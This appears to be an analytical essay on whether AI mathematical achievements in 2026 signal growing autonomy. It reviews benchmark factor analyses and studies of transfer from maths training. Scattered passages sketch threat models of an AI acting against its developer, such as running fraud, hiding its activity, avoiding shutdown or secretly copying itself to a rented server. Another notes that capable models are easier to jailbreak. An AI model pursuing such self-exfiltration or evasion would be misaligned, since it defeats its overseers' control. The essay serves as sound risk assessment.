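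This surprised the staff, who decided Navier–Stokes was now the most promising target. They moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and gave them the new solution to build on. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and put them into new prompts. They also switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model partway through. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents and received the pooled ideas. It finished about 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check the Lean version.

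The agents found the mathematics, but people decided which problem looked promising, when to shift resources and which ideas to spread. Those decisions are a large part of long-horizon planning. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* accurately refers to "autonomous AI agents under their direction".

The origin of the approach is also disputed. Scientific American reports that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa originally developed it. Tristan Buckmaster, who had solved a related problem with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, alleged that OpenAI had heard of their progress and adopted the same method. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the pair's work before it was released, though it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. The dispute matters for autonomy because choosing a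 good route is part of planning, so a human hint would make the agents' choice less impressive. However, OpenAI says it assigned groups to every official version anyway.

The agents also did not have to obtain the resources they used. They sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The software developer Simon Willison estimated that the tokens for all the problems OpenAI attempted would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, which puts Navier–Stokes' share at about $6.5 million. An AI acting against its developer's wishes would have to find that money or computing power itself.

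### One prompt and three hours

Other results needed far less computing. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results that an early version of Astra had found by August, including solutions to three Erdős problems. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes the company's estimate that the tokens for all ten would cost roughly $2,000. People then used the same model to turn the arguments into papers.

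On October 6, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given a model (TechSpot, *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, 2026). Most of the results each came from a single prompt to a single agent (Dent, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, 2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result took as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

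*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examines the release in detail. Of the 372 problems, 63% have full solutions, another 27% have solutions in special cases, and 42% have complete Lean proofs. Within days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which is normal in research mathematics. It published its prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten results, so it is hard for outsiders to judge how much guidance the model received on the others.

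If most of the prompts were as simple as OpenAI indicates, the October results needed less human management than Navier–Stokes. They are also weaker evidence of long-horizon planning, because three hours is a short time to sustain a plan. A harder theorem used to suggest longer sustained work, but that connection has weakened as models have become faster at mathematics. OpenAI said that one proof did not come from its standard procedure. That proof is 199 pages long and rules out part of the region where there could have been a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers.

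A success rate of about 9% is also much more useful in mathematics than it would be elsewhere. OpenAI could discard some 3,600 failures and lose only the computing used to produce them. An agent that attempted 4,000 frauds and failed at 3,600 of them would soon be discovered.

### Do formal proofs say more about sustained work?

To *formalise* a known proof is to rewrite it so that a computer can check it. This takes less insight than finding a new proof, but it is better evidence of sustained and coordinated work, because thousands of pieces must fit together and a bad definition near the start can spoil everything that depends on it.

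In September, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) announced the first complete computer-checked proof that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had published the original 129-page proof in 1995. Anthropic's model Claude worked "largely autonomously" over 11 days, writing 13 million lines of Lean and proving 29,500 intermediate theorems.

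*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes the human help that the word "largely" allowed for. One researcher directed dozens of agents. Claude's early attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively, which was their most serious planning failure. The solution was Prove2Me, a platform that an Anthropic researcher had designed with colleagues at Columbia University. It links each statement to the smaller statements its proof needs, so any agent can look up which pieces are ready to work on.

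In November Anthropic repeated the project without the platform or the researcher's steering. A team of 1,000 agents finished in 28.7 hours, using a third as many output tokens and producing a proof one-seventh as long. The agents had ordinary programming tools and a shared database, where they claimed tasks, left notes and logged finished work. This is probably the best evidence of growing autonomy among the mathematical results of 2026, because two months earlier the same job had needed special software and a human manager.

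The agents still had a lot of help. Anthropic gave them 59 milestones on the way to the theorem, a one-sentence sketch of the route and 47 lemmas (smaller theorems) from the September proof. It made one agent the leader and told the other 999 to expect work from it. During the run, the leader received 19 automatic reminders that gave the time left and encouraged it to keep going. In earlier trials on a single machine, more than half of the runs with 100 agents had to stop or restart because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. People fixed this by giving each agent its own virtual machine.

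The run also lasted only 28.7 hours. A thousand agents working that long do more than three years of continuous work in total, but they don't have to keep a plan working as circumstances change over three years.

The largest formalisation took longer. It covered the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of the finite groups that mathematicians use to describe symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original 15,000-page proof. According to Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company's staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days to produce 43.1 million lines of Lean. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists 31 human contributors and includes the blueprint that the agents received at the start. The project ran into a problem in one published argument and took a different route.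 Recovering from an unexpected obstacle is part of autonomy, but with so many people involved, it is unclear how much of the recovery was the agents' work.

In an earlier Chinese project on the same classification, the longest run lasted 9.17 days, according to the China Science Daily report *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026). The system recorded failed approaches so that it would not repeat them, and it condensed its working information hundreds of times to keep the project coherent. Whenever it found something doubtful in the source texts, it stopped and referred the question to a person. Nine days is much longer than most AI tasks take, but an agent that was hiding its activity could not ask for help so freely.

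| Result | Agents and time | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 1983 optimisation method (October 2025) | ChatGPT, several days | Checked every attempt and chose what to keep |
| Unit distance (May 2026) | One general-purpose model | Chose a set of problems and checked the proof |
| Navier–Stokes (September) | About 10,000 agents, 88 hours | Chose the target, moved agents and pooled their ideas |
| OpenAI's 372 results (October) | Usually one agent, about three hours of computing | Chose about 4,000 problems and wrote the prompts |
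| Fermat, first version (September) | Dozens of agents, 11 days | Directed the work and supplied the platform |
| Fermat, second version (November) | 1,000 agents, 28.7 hours | Set milestones and a hierarchy, then did not steer |
| Finite simple groups (October) | Dozens of agents, 24 days | Supplied a blueprint and directed the work |

### What mathematics leaves out

Even a month of unsupervised mathematics would only partly test an AI's capacity for dangerous autonomy. An AI running a criminal operation would face hidden information, irreversible mistakes, opponents, unclear goals and slow feedback, all of which are largely absent from a mathematical project.

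Whether a proof is correct depends only on its assumptions and logic, while a fraudster has to guess what a bank's security team has already noticed. An agent can delete a false lemma and start again, but it can't take back an email that has aroused suspicion. A security team also changes its passwords when an attacker gets close, whereas the equations of fluid flow stay the same while someone works on them. The defeats of the Go program KataGo showed that even a superhuman planner can do badly against an opponent who has studied its weaknesses.

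Mathematical goals are unusually clear, too. The agents that formalised Fermat's Last Theorem had 60 exact statements to prove, and a program could check whether they had succeeded. An agent trying to gain influence over a ministry would have no such test. It would have to decide what counts as progress, and an early mistake might not become apparent for months.

The contrast isn't total, because a mathematician also has to judge when to give up. Lean can reject a faulty step but can't detect that an agent's whole strategy is hopeless. Large teams of agents also create some hidden information, because no agent knows everything the others are doing. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) found that agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools, with clear requests and clear answers. They struggle with long-lived peers that have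 their own goals and no clear hierarchy. The second Fermat run had a leader and a common goal, so it avoided this harder kind of cooperation.

### The case for a large update

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, treated the unit distance proof as a warning about AI in general. MIRI's short May memo, *The Erdős Proof and AI Capabilities* (2026), notes that a general-purpose model found the proof. It describes the result as part of a trend towards autonomous problem-solving, in which AI systems can now carry out long and novel chains of reasoning.

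MIRI accepts that agents do best where results are easy to check, but points out that some dangerous fields meet that condition. One is hacking, where Claude Mythos turned up security flaws by the thousand, including some in all the leading browsers and operating systems. In July an Anthropic model also found a serious attack on HAWK, a proposed standard for digital signatures. Much AI research is also easy to check, and according to the memo, OpenAI and Anthropic intend to use AI to improve future models with minimal human oversight. If that succeeds, a weakness in today's models may be little comfort, because those models could help build successors without it.

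Some evidence suggests that the same advances improve both mathematical ability and agents. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025) reports that OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek said the company's 2025 olympiad result and its ChatGPT agent came from the same reinforcement learning system. Whether training on mathematics itself makes a model better at acting is a separate question that requires experiments. In an interview with Scientific American, Alexander Wei of OpenAI described mathematical progress as progress in the length of tasks, with models moving from school exercises that take a skilled person seconds, to competition problems that take ten minutes, to olympiad problems that take 90 minutes.

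The memo is too quick to infer agency from reasoning. A long proof and a long operation both consist of many dependent steps, but someone writing a proof can inspect every earlier step at any time, and those steps don't change. MIRI's argument is much better for hacking and the measurable parts of AI research, where it doesn't depend on that inference.

### The case for a small update

Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, made a well-known case for caution in an interview with Epoch AI before the breakthroughs of 2026. He argued that mathematical ability has many dimensions and that models were strong in some and weak in others. They were better than he was at proving inequalities, for example, but poor at algebraic geometry. He thought the biggest obstacle to high-quality AI research in mathematics was that models could not do a task that takes a person six months,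 and that the same obstacle stood in the way of automating anything else.

Litt predicted that AI would not autonomously solve any of the Millennium problems in the next ten years. OpenAI's agents solved one in September 2026. People steered that effort, but Litt still badly underestimated what AI could contribute.

The October results suggest that models can often find important proofs in a few hours, which makes the proofs weaker evidence about six-month tasks than Litt's argument implied. If great theorems required six months of sustained work, as he thought, an AI that proved one would have shown that it could sustain such work. Litt underestimated AI's mathematical ability, but he gave part of the explanation for these quick proofs when he said that many open problems mainly lack attention, because perhaps ten people in the world understand the question.

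In August, Schneier (2026) argued in *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* that AI's results were either counterexamples or new applications of known techniques, and that no AI had yet built a substantial new theory. Leech and colleagues count counterexamples in only 21% of the October results. The point about known techniques has held up better. Even the 199-page proof, by its own description, mainly makes two existing methods work together. But an AI could run a fraud or break into a power company without inventing any new theory, so a lack of originality is weak evidence of safety.

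Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan make a more relevant argument in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They call AI transformative and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research, but they see a "growing chasm" between its performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. If they are right, another proof mostly shows that AI has improved further on verifiable tasks, where it was already strong. They also expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. That is more reassuring about the economy than about misuse, because a small criminal group needs few people's agreement to change how it works.

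### Skills that have lagged behind

If the proofs reflect a general rise in ability, skills that are hard to check or that seem too easy to bother testing should have improved too, which the other case doesn't imply.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026) tests models on questions that are easy for people. Google researchers built its 544 questions from ones that some model had already got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when they had to answer consistently across repeated tries and close variants of each question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text.

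These results fit neither case perfectly. Scores of 96% or more on questions chosen to trip models up suggest that models have mostly improved at the easy skills too. But the drop to 86% matters for autonomy, because an agent on a long task meets many small variations of the same situation and needs to handle nearly all of them. The errors are concentrated in vision, so they will probably affect agents that have to read screens, maps or security cameras much more than agents that work through text and code.

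Judging research proposals is a harder case for MIRI. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for humans. In November, Sarah Wang reran the test on three newer models (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*). Two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it, even though an earlier Astra model had formalised the Navier–Stokes proof in under a day.

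With only 92 pairs, someone who guessed every answer would usually score between about 40% and 60%. The rerun is therefore poor evidence that newer models have become worse at this, but it is evidence against a large improvement. The original gap between the best model and humans is too wide for luck to easily explain. Some labels may also be wrong, because they record expert opinion and experts can misjudge which proposal would work.

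For MIRI's argument, the result is stronger evidence about some parts of AI research than others. Models can write code and run experiments whose results a computer can score, and progress in mathematics is a reasonable sign of progress in that work. The proofs are much weaker evidence that models can take over choosing which experiments are worth running, which is closer to what OpenAI's staff did when they abandoned the other Millennium problems for Navier–Stokes.

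## Do models that do well on one test do well on the others?

Models that do well on one test mostly do well on the others. When a company releases a model, it usually publishes results on a dozen or more *benchmarks* (standard sets of questions or tasks), and the new model tends to beat its predecessor on nearly all of them. Epoch AI compared model rankings across 17 benchmarks. The median rank correlation between two benchmarks was 0.73, where 1 means that both rank the models in the same order and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated. The correlation was only slightly lower for benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding (0.68), than for benchmarks from the same category (0.79).

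If models improve at mathematics and coding together, they might also improve at planning and persuasion, and a famous proof would then be a sign of progress in all four. This inference depends on why the scores rise together and which skills the tests cover.

### Turning many scores into one

The usual way to look for a common factor behind such correlations is *principal component analysis*. It starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each test, rescaled so that every test has the same average and the same spread. A program then finds the weights, one per test, that make the models' weighted totals differ as much as possible. That weighted total is the first component. Each later component captures as much of the remaining variation as possible.

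Suppose every pair among three tests has a correlation of 0.7. Each test then gets the same weight, so the first component is a model's average score, and it accounts for (1 + 2 × 0.7)/3 = 80% of the variation. If the tests were uncorrelated, the first component would still account for about a third. Researchers therefore compare the result with what random data would produce. When the first component accounts for clearly more variation than it would in random data and gives every test a positive weight, they call it a *general capability factor*.

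Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds a general capability factor that explains about half the variation in the benchmark data. The benchmarks' weights on this factor are all positive and fairly similar.

Epoch AI also publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which places models on one scale even if they took different tests. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that makes it possible to compare students who sat different exams. Each model has a capability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

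expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope controls how quickly scores change around that point. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (2025) at 150.

WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has one of 0.21. A model with a capability of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and about 25% on ARC-AGI. A model with a capability of 150 should score 59% and 72%. The same ten-point improvement adds 20 percentage points on WeirdML and 47 on ARC-AGI, so a sudden jump on a single benchmark may only mean that the benchmark has a steep slope.

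A program looks for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores at once, which works because many models have scores on some of the same tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) fitted an earlier version to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark.

The single number in Epoch's index explained, on average, 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. This fit is the evidence for a general factor. Epoch's ability to calculate the number is not evidence, because the index is built on the assumption that one number is enough.

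### Good at mathematics, worse at using a computer

After the general factor, Epoch AI found one more component that barely stood out from noise. Tests in which a model acts over many steps, such as working in a simulated company (0.42) or operating a computer (0.37 and 0.35), have positive weights on it. Understanding video (−0.35) and the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics (−0.26), have negative weights. Epoch named the component "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models were at one end and OpenAI's models were at the other.

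This small component affects what we can infer about a model's autonomy from a proof it produces. Among models with the same general score, those that were better at the hardest mathematics tended to be worse agents. The general factor also depends little on tests of agents. Twelve benchmarks carry 80% of its weight, and they include tests of fixing software and playing games, but none of the tests of office work or general computer use. The finding that models good at one thing are good at everything therefore rests mainly on tests of answering questions and writing code.

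The pattern probably reflects what each company chose to work on in 2024 and 2025. It didn't last for Anthropic, since Claude was formalising Fermat's Last Theorem by September 2026.

### One factor, three or eighteen?

Other researchers have found different numbers of factors in similar data. In 2023 Ryan Burnell and colleagues found three, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. The same year David Ilić found only one, and in 2024 he and Gilles Gignac again found a single dominant factor.

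Most later analyses also found one dominant factor. They include *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026). According to Krakauer, the equivalent factor in tests of human intelligence typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation.

| Analysis | Models | Tests | Share of variation in the main factor |
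|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Ren and colleagues | 26 | 12 | 71% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

The ADeLe Team, a research group that opposes single-number scores, attributes the disagreement to models that keep changing and tests that are too alike. Changes in the models matter because a skill that every tested model has, or that every one lacks, doesn't affect which models score higher, so it cannot appear as a factor. On the tests, the team points out that Epoch's analysis used mostly reasoning and mathematics benchmarks, and we should expect models that are good at some reasoning tests to be good at others.

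The ADeLe Team's own method starts from a list of 18 abilities, including comprehension, attention and knowledge of various sciences. The researchers rate how much of each ability a question demands, work out how much of each a model has, and compare the two to predict whether the model will answer correctly. Given one question that a model got right and one that it got wrong, both from kinds of task the method had not seen, the method rated the first as more likely to be answered correctly 73% to 85% of the time, depending on the model. This is useful for predicting results on individual questions, because a general score cannot distinguish between them. But the 15 models tested were from early 2025 or before, and they were answering questions, not working as agents.

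The same ratings show that some benchmarks match their labels poorly. The team compared the abilities that the designers of 14 benchmarks said they were measuring with the abilities the questions required. The agreement score was at most 40%, and it was zero for nine benchmarks. Psychologists say a test has *construct validity* if it measures what it is supposed to measure. A correlation between a "reasoning" test and a "planning" test is little evidence that the two abilities are related if both tests mostly reward the same background knowledge.

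### Why old and small models exaggerate the factor

Epoch AI warns that benchmarks tend to correlate more strongly when the models tested come from a wide range of dates, because a model from 2025 beats one from 2019 at nearly everything. Similarly, among children aged 5 to 15, the taller ones know more words because they are older, but height barely predicts vocabulary among ten-year-olds. Epoch AI's data on *time horizons* (the length of task a model can complete, in human working time) cover such a range, from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025.

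That warning applies to a striking result in Ho and colleagues' paper. Their general score explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of models' time horizons, while a typical single benchmark explained 62%. Some of that agreement arises because newer models have both higher general scores and longer time horizons, so the result is weaker evidence than it looks that general capability extends to long tasks.

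Krakauer tried to remove the effect of time by fitting a straight line to scores by release date for each of five benchmarks and keeping only how far each model was above or below the line. The remaining correlations between benchmarks still averaged 0.71, and the main factor's share of the variation fell from 90% to 77%, so release date explains only part of the factor's strength. A model that is unusually good at mathematics for its date also tends to be unusually good at science questions and coding.

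Krakauer also argues that the factor is weakening as companies release specialised reasoning models. Across four benchmarks, it accounted for 92% of the variation among models released from March 2023 to March 2024 and 64% among those released from September 2024 onwards. The later group contains only four models, too few to establish a trend.

Krakauer's other evidence for specialisation is weaker than it looks. After he subtracted the general factor, seven of the ten correlations between tests turned negative. But the factor weights the five tests almost equally, so subtracting it is much like subtracting each model's average. Each model's remaining scores then add up to about zero, so a model above its average on some tests has to be below it on others. This alone would produce an average correlation of about −0.25, close to the −0.24 Krakauer found.

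Adjusting for release date still leaves the effect of model size, because companies release small and large models at the same time. Kearns (2025) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the dominant factor in earlier studies largely reflects model size. Kearns built a statistical model in which size influences several capabilities and those capabilities influence test scores, allowing for some error. In this analysis the dominant factor disappeared, and the statistical model predicted scores on unfamiliar tests better than earlier methods based on size.

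News about AI achievements is nearly always about the newest and largest models. If a correlation between test scores comes partly from comparing these models with older and smaller ones, it will overstate how much we can infer about a leading model's other skills from its success in mathematics. The best evidence would come from comparing leading models from the same few months, but there are never many of those.

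### One ability, or many that companies pay for?

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general factor. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does on seemingly unrelated tasks, and developers can improve the model only by raising that ability. In the "contingent" world, models have many abilities that must be improved separately, but developers pay to improve them all at once because customers want models that can do everything. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

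In the deep world, a model that proves a famous conjecture has gained something that should also help it plan an operation or win a stranger's trust, even if nobody trained it to do so. The proof's likelihood ratio for those skills would be well above 1. In the contingent world, the proof is mainly evidence that a company invested in mathematics, so its likelihood ratio for an unrelated skill would be close to 1 unless the company was also paying to improve that skill.

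The contingent world isn't necessarily safer, because companies want to sell some of the dangerous capabilities. An agent that can run a project for a month without supervision would be very valuable to them, so they will pay to develop autonomy and long-horizon planning whether or not mathematics helps. In that world, a company's spending on training for office work would be a better sign of coming autonomy than its models' mathematical results. The two worlds differ most over skills with few paying customers, such as a model's ability to avoid shutdown or secretly copy itself to a rented server. These skills would arrive along with the others in the deep world, but would lag behind in the contingent world unless training for other skills happened to produce them.

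Epoch AI leans slightly towards the view that a model's strengths depend on what its developer trains it to do, rather than on one general ability. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and its models at the time were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers were also spending heavily on specialised training data, which would be less necessary if one ability governed everything.

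Two results from 2026 support opposite answers. The first is OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture, which came from a general-purpose model that the company had not trained specifically for mathematics, as the deep world predicts. This evidence is weakened because general-purpose reasoning models are usually trained partly on mathematics problems, as DeepSeek's R1 was. The second result is that GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance at choosing between research proposals in a year of extraordinary progress in mathematics. If a single ability governed both mathematics and choosing proposals, the model should have scored higher.

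Epoch AI suggests a better test: find an unusual benchmark that has not leaked into training data and see whether scores on it follow the general factor. It has since built a candidate, EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to test whether models learn from experience. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that models struggle with it. The relevant question is whether models with higher general scores do better at the game. Low scores alone don't answer it, because a test can be too hard for today's models even if the general factor reflects a deep underlying ability. There is also a selection effect, since benchmarks on which the best models do badly attract more attention than those that fit the usual pattern.

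The evidence so far is consistent with similar skills improving together and dissimilar ones mostly needing separate work. Correlations between test scores can't show how far an improvement in one skill spreads to others, because developers change many things between one model and the next. Measuring that requires controlled experiments, in which researchers train a model on one skill and test it on the others.

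### Forecasting agents from a general score

A factor can be useful for forecasting even if nobody knows what causes it. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) used one to predict how well AI agents would do in January 2026. They first fitted a straight line to leading models' general scores against release date. Then they fitted an S-shaped curve, like the one in the ECI formula, to predict benchmark results from general scores.

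They tested this on past data from 38 models and six benchmarks, using only earlier models to predict the scores of later ones. With the first principal component as the general score, the typical error for leading models was 8.2 percentage points, compared with 12.5 points when predicting each benchmark directly from the date. For the real forecast they used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers, because almost every leading model had a rating. The error using these ratings was 9.5 points.

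The main forecast was for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs for agents to fix. Pimpale and colleagues predicted scores of 54% for models using simple tools and 87% for models with the best available setup. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and OpenAI reported 80.0% for GPT-5.2 the following month. The higher forecast was slightly too optimistic, although flaws in the benchmark may explain some of the gap. OpenAI said in February 2026 that many of the tests it had audited rejected correct solutions.

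The lower forecast was much too low. Opus 4.5 scored about 74% on the benchmark's own leaderboard for a deliberately simple agent. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecast could be too low because they fitted their curves mostly to models from before the rise of reasoning models. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning model appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 for models that don't reason at length.

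Their central estimate was that the best agents would reach 90% on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, in December 2026, with a 95% range starting in April 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview released to partners that April had essentially reached the top of the benchmark. That is the start of the range, about eight months before the central estimate.

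These results are respectable for a method that uses only a model's release date. But the errors went in both directions, and the larger one was on the more dangerous skill. A government that planned its cyber defences around the central estimate would have been eight months late.

### Do hazardous skills follow the same factor?

Models with higher general capability also tend to score higher on tests of hazardous knowledge. In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues used 12 ordinary benchmarks to calculate a general capability score for each of 26 chat models. They compared these scores with results on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help someone build weapons or attack computers. The correlations were 0.88 for biology, 0.81 for chemistry and 0.86 for cybersecurity. (The paper gives them as negative numbers because it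 reverses the WMDP scores so that higher means safer.) The average correlation between pairs of the ordinary benchmarks was 0.68.

A developer who makes a model better at science and reasoning should therefore expect it to know more about weapons too, unless the developer removes that knowledge. This is the clearest case of general progress also increasing a hazardous ability. However, that ability is only knowledge, and in the laboratory trial with 153 participants, access to AI did not significantly help people complete the work.

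Ren and colleagues also measured how well models resisted *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around safety training. Across three kinds of attack, the correlation between resistance and general capability was between −0.28 and −0.43, so the more capable models were somewhat easier to jailbreak. Misuse depends on both a model's knowledge and its resistance, and a general capability score tracks only the knowledge well.

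Newer evidence on hacking comes from agents that carry out attacks. The general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* adds 34 of them to calculate a separate Cyber ECI. The Cyber ECI rises at about the same pace as the general index, but Epoch scales all its domain scores to match the general trend, so the similar pace is not evidence that hacking and general ability improve together. Readers can use the Cyber ECI to spot a sudden jump by one model, but not to tell whether hacking has progressed faster than mathematics over several years.

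None of the benchmarks with large weights in either of Epoch's components measures persuasion, so those results cannot show whether persuasion correlates with the general factor.

The factor is least informative about skills that no model has yet. If every model scores zero at running a covert operation for a month, the scores don't vary, so they can't correlate with anything. Ho and colleagues say that the ECI formula's difficulty estimates for new benchmarks on which few models do well are especially uncertain, and probably too high. Forecasters could measure how such a skill relates to general capability only after some models had started to acquire it, which would leave little time to prepare.

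## Does training on mathematics make a model better at acting?

Researchers test for *transfer*, where training in one skill improves another, by training a model further on mathematics alone and measuring its other skills before and after. This training often makes models better at answering science questions and solving logic puzzles. There is much less evidence that it makes them better at acting, which here means working over many steps with tools.

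### Learning by imitation and learning by reward

Most of the experiments use one of two training methods. In *supervised fine-tuning*, a model learns to imitate worked solutions, often written by a stronger model, by predicting each next word. In *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts problems itself and receives a reward for each attempt that reaches the right answer.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared the two methods across more than 20 open models that were good at mathematics. They used four tests of mathematics, four of other reasoning (science, coding, planning and medicine) and four that need little reasoning, such as following instructions. For each test they calculated the relative gain, which is the change in score divided by the score before training. Their Transferability Index for a group of tests is:

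index = 100 × average relative gain in the group / average relative gain in mathematics

If a model's mathematics scores rise by half and its other scores by a tenth, the index is 20. A negative index means the model got better at mathematics and worse at the rest.

All nine imitation-trained models in the comparison had a negative index on the non-reasoning tests, while five of the six models trained with reinforcement learning had a positive one. The methods differed less on other reasoning tests. Eight of the nine imitation models had a positive index, and two of the reinforcement learning models scored lower than most of them.

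Those models also differed in their starting points and training data, so Huan and colleagues ran a controlled experiment. They trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model with 14 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. For imitation, a larger Qwen model wrote the solutions, with long reasoning in one version and without it in another. For reinforcement learning, they rewarded only a correct final answer. The table gives percentage scores on eight of the 12 tests.

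| Test | Before training | Imitation, long reasoning | Imitation, no long reasoning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 16.0 | 55.7 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 48.7 | 57.7 |
| Coding | 29.7 | 21.9 | 23.5 | 40.6 |
| Planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 69.3 | 65.4 |
| Medical examinations | 37.6 | 34.8 | 35.0 | 40.2 |
| Questions about a passage | 10.0 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 28.2 |
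| Following instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 |
| Spotting false statements | 35.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 40.7 |

Reinforcement learning raised the score on all 12 tests. Imitation made the model worse at coding and much worse at following instructions. An example from Huan and colleagues suggests why. They asked each model for a resignation email and counted the tokens that the original model would have ranked differently. The reinforcement learning model's email had 14 and the imitation model's had 158. Many of the 158 were words such as "wait" and "alternatively", because the model had learned to second-guess itself from the mathematics solutions. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that imitation caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning, across several datasets, model families and sizes.

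### When imitation does transfer

Imitating worked solutions can improve a model's general reasoning, depending partly on the solutions. In *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?* (2025), Zhou, Xu and colleagues tested a 32-billion-parameter model that had learned from long, self-checking solutions to about 1,000 questions, mostly in mathematics. It improved on five of six tests of general reasoning. When they instead trained the model on shortened solutions to the same questions, it got worse on five of the six. Another model learned from only 817 long solutions, all mathematical, and improved on all six tests, with its score on logic puzzles rising from 26.4% to 44.5%.

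Huan and colleagues' audit also includes both long-solution models, and gives them a positive index for other reasoning and a negative one for the non-reasoning tests. The two studies therefore agree more than their headline findings suggest. Training on long mathematical solutions makes a model reason for longer, which improves its answers to hard questions but worsens its answers to easy ones.

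Later work complicates the contrast between the methods. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) found the same weak transfer from imitation after short training, but a different outcome after longer training. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train two model families, Qwen3 and Gemma-3, on the same mathematics problems, and their scores on many other tests moved in opposite directions. A result from one open model may therefore not hold for another, let alone for a model many times its size.

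### A planning score that rose too easily

Of the results in Huan and colleagues' table, planning seems the most relevant to autonomy. The score rose from 10.7% to between 65% and 69%, probably mostly because the model formatted its answers differently rather than because training on mathematics transferred to a dangerous capability.

The planning test was multiple-choice, and random guessing would beat the base model's 10.7% if each question had nine or fewer options. A model that scores below chance is usually failing to give an answer that the grading program can read. The base model had learned to continue text and had little practice in answering questions on request. The three trained versions scored within four points of one another, although they differed greatly in mathematics, coding and following instructions. A real gain in planning would more likely have varied with the training,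 whereas any of the three methods could have taught the model to pick an option and state it clearly. Huan and colleagues did not test this explanation directly, which they could have done by training another copy of the model on the answer format alone.

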